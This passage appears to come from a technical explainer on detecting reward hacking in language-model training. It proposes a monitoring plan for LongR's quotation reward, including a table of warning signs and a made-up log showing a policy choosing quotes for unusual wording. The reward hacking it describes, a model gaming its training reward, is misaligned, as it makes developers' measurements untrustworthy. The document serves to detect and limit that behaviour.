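| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

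When response lengths were similar, targeted questions had 0.319 more gain than generic ones under the full method, but 0.055 less without the gate. This is good evidence that the suspected exploit is real and that the gate limits it.

The check has limits. It counts a request for an order number as targeted even if the agent doesn't need one. The shares in the top 10% also depend on how often the agent asks each kind of question, so the average gains are easier to interpret. The check covers only the exploit that the researchers anticipated.

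Developers could easily apply the approach to LongR by labeling a sample of quotes as relevant evidence, irrelevant details or boilerplate, and tracking which kinds make up the top 10% by contextual reward. They should compare quotes whose losses without the document are similar, as Kong and colleagues compared questions with similar response lengths.

### A monitoring plan for a quotation reward

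For a reward like LongR's, developers could start by running the policy on a fixed set of validation questions and documents every 25 steps. The training reward alone is not enough to detect exploitation, and each of the other measurements can mislead.

| What to log | Pattern that suggests exploitation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual reward from the training scorer and from a scorer of another family | The training scorer's reward rises and the other levels off | The second scorer handles long documents poorly |
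| Quotes' losses with and without the document, logged separately | Loss without the document climbs steadily | The policy has learned to find specific details |
| Share of quotes that people judge relevant | It falls while the contextual reward rises | The policy now quotes background that people undervalue |
| Number and length of quotes | Responses shrink to one short, distinctive quote | Most questions need only one passage |
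| Accuracy, and contextual reward for right and wrong answers separately | Contextual reward rises mainly in wrong answers | The policy finds the evidence but can't yet reason from it |
| Accuracy when forced to answer without the document | It rises together with the contextual reward | The policy has become better at guessing |

Here is a made-up log. For simplicity, all quotes at a given step have the same losses.

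| Step | Training scorer's reward | Second scorer's reward | Loss alone | Loss with query and document | Relevant quotes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 2.4 | 1.08 | 50% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 2.7 | 0.81 | 66% | 50% |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 4.0 | 0.72 | 58% | 50% |

The first hundred steps look healthy, because relevance, accuracy and both scorers' rewards all improve. After that, the training scorer's reward rises by 0.12 and the second scorer's by only 0.02. Quotes become much harder to predict without the document, fewer of them are relevant, and accuracy stops improving. These changes suggest that the policy is now choosing quotes for their unusual wording.

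If these figures came from the training documents, they could have an explanation other than reward hacking. LongR's training switches to longer documents halfway through, and these could contain more unusual details and make relevance and accuracy harder to maintain. The validation documents should therefore stay the same throughout. If the pattern also appears there, the switch to longer training documents can't fully explain it, although the policy may still have adapted to those documents.

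Detecting the fall in relevance also requires a large enough sample. With 200 labelled quotes at each step, the difference between 66% and 58% has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 800, the standard error is about 2.4 points. Developers can save effort by first reading the quotes on which the two scorers disagree most, but they should estimate the overall share of relevant quotes from a random sample.

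If the warning persists, they could pause training and stress-test the quotes that gained most. They could also continue from step 100 without the contextual reward. If relevance then recovers and accuracy improves, the contextual reward was probably causing the problem.

None of these measurements shows whether the policy relies on its quotes, so the plan should also include document-editing tests at a few checkpoints. Developers should keep all monitoring scores out of the reward, because a policy trained on them could learn to exploit them too. Even choosing among many checkpoints by the second scorer's reward would favour those it happens to overrate, so the final evaluation needs new questions and human judgements that were not used to make the choice.
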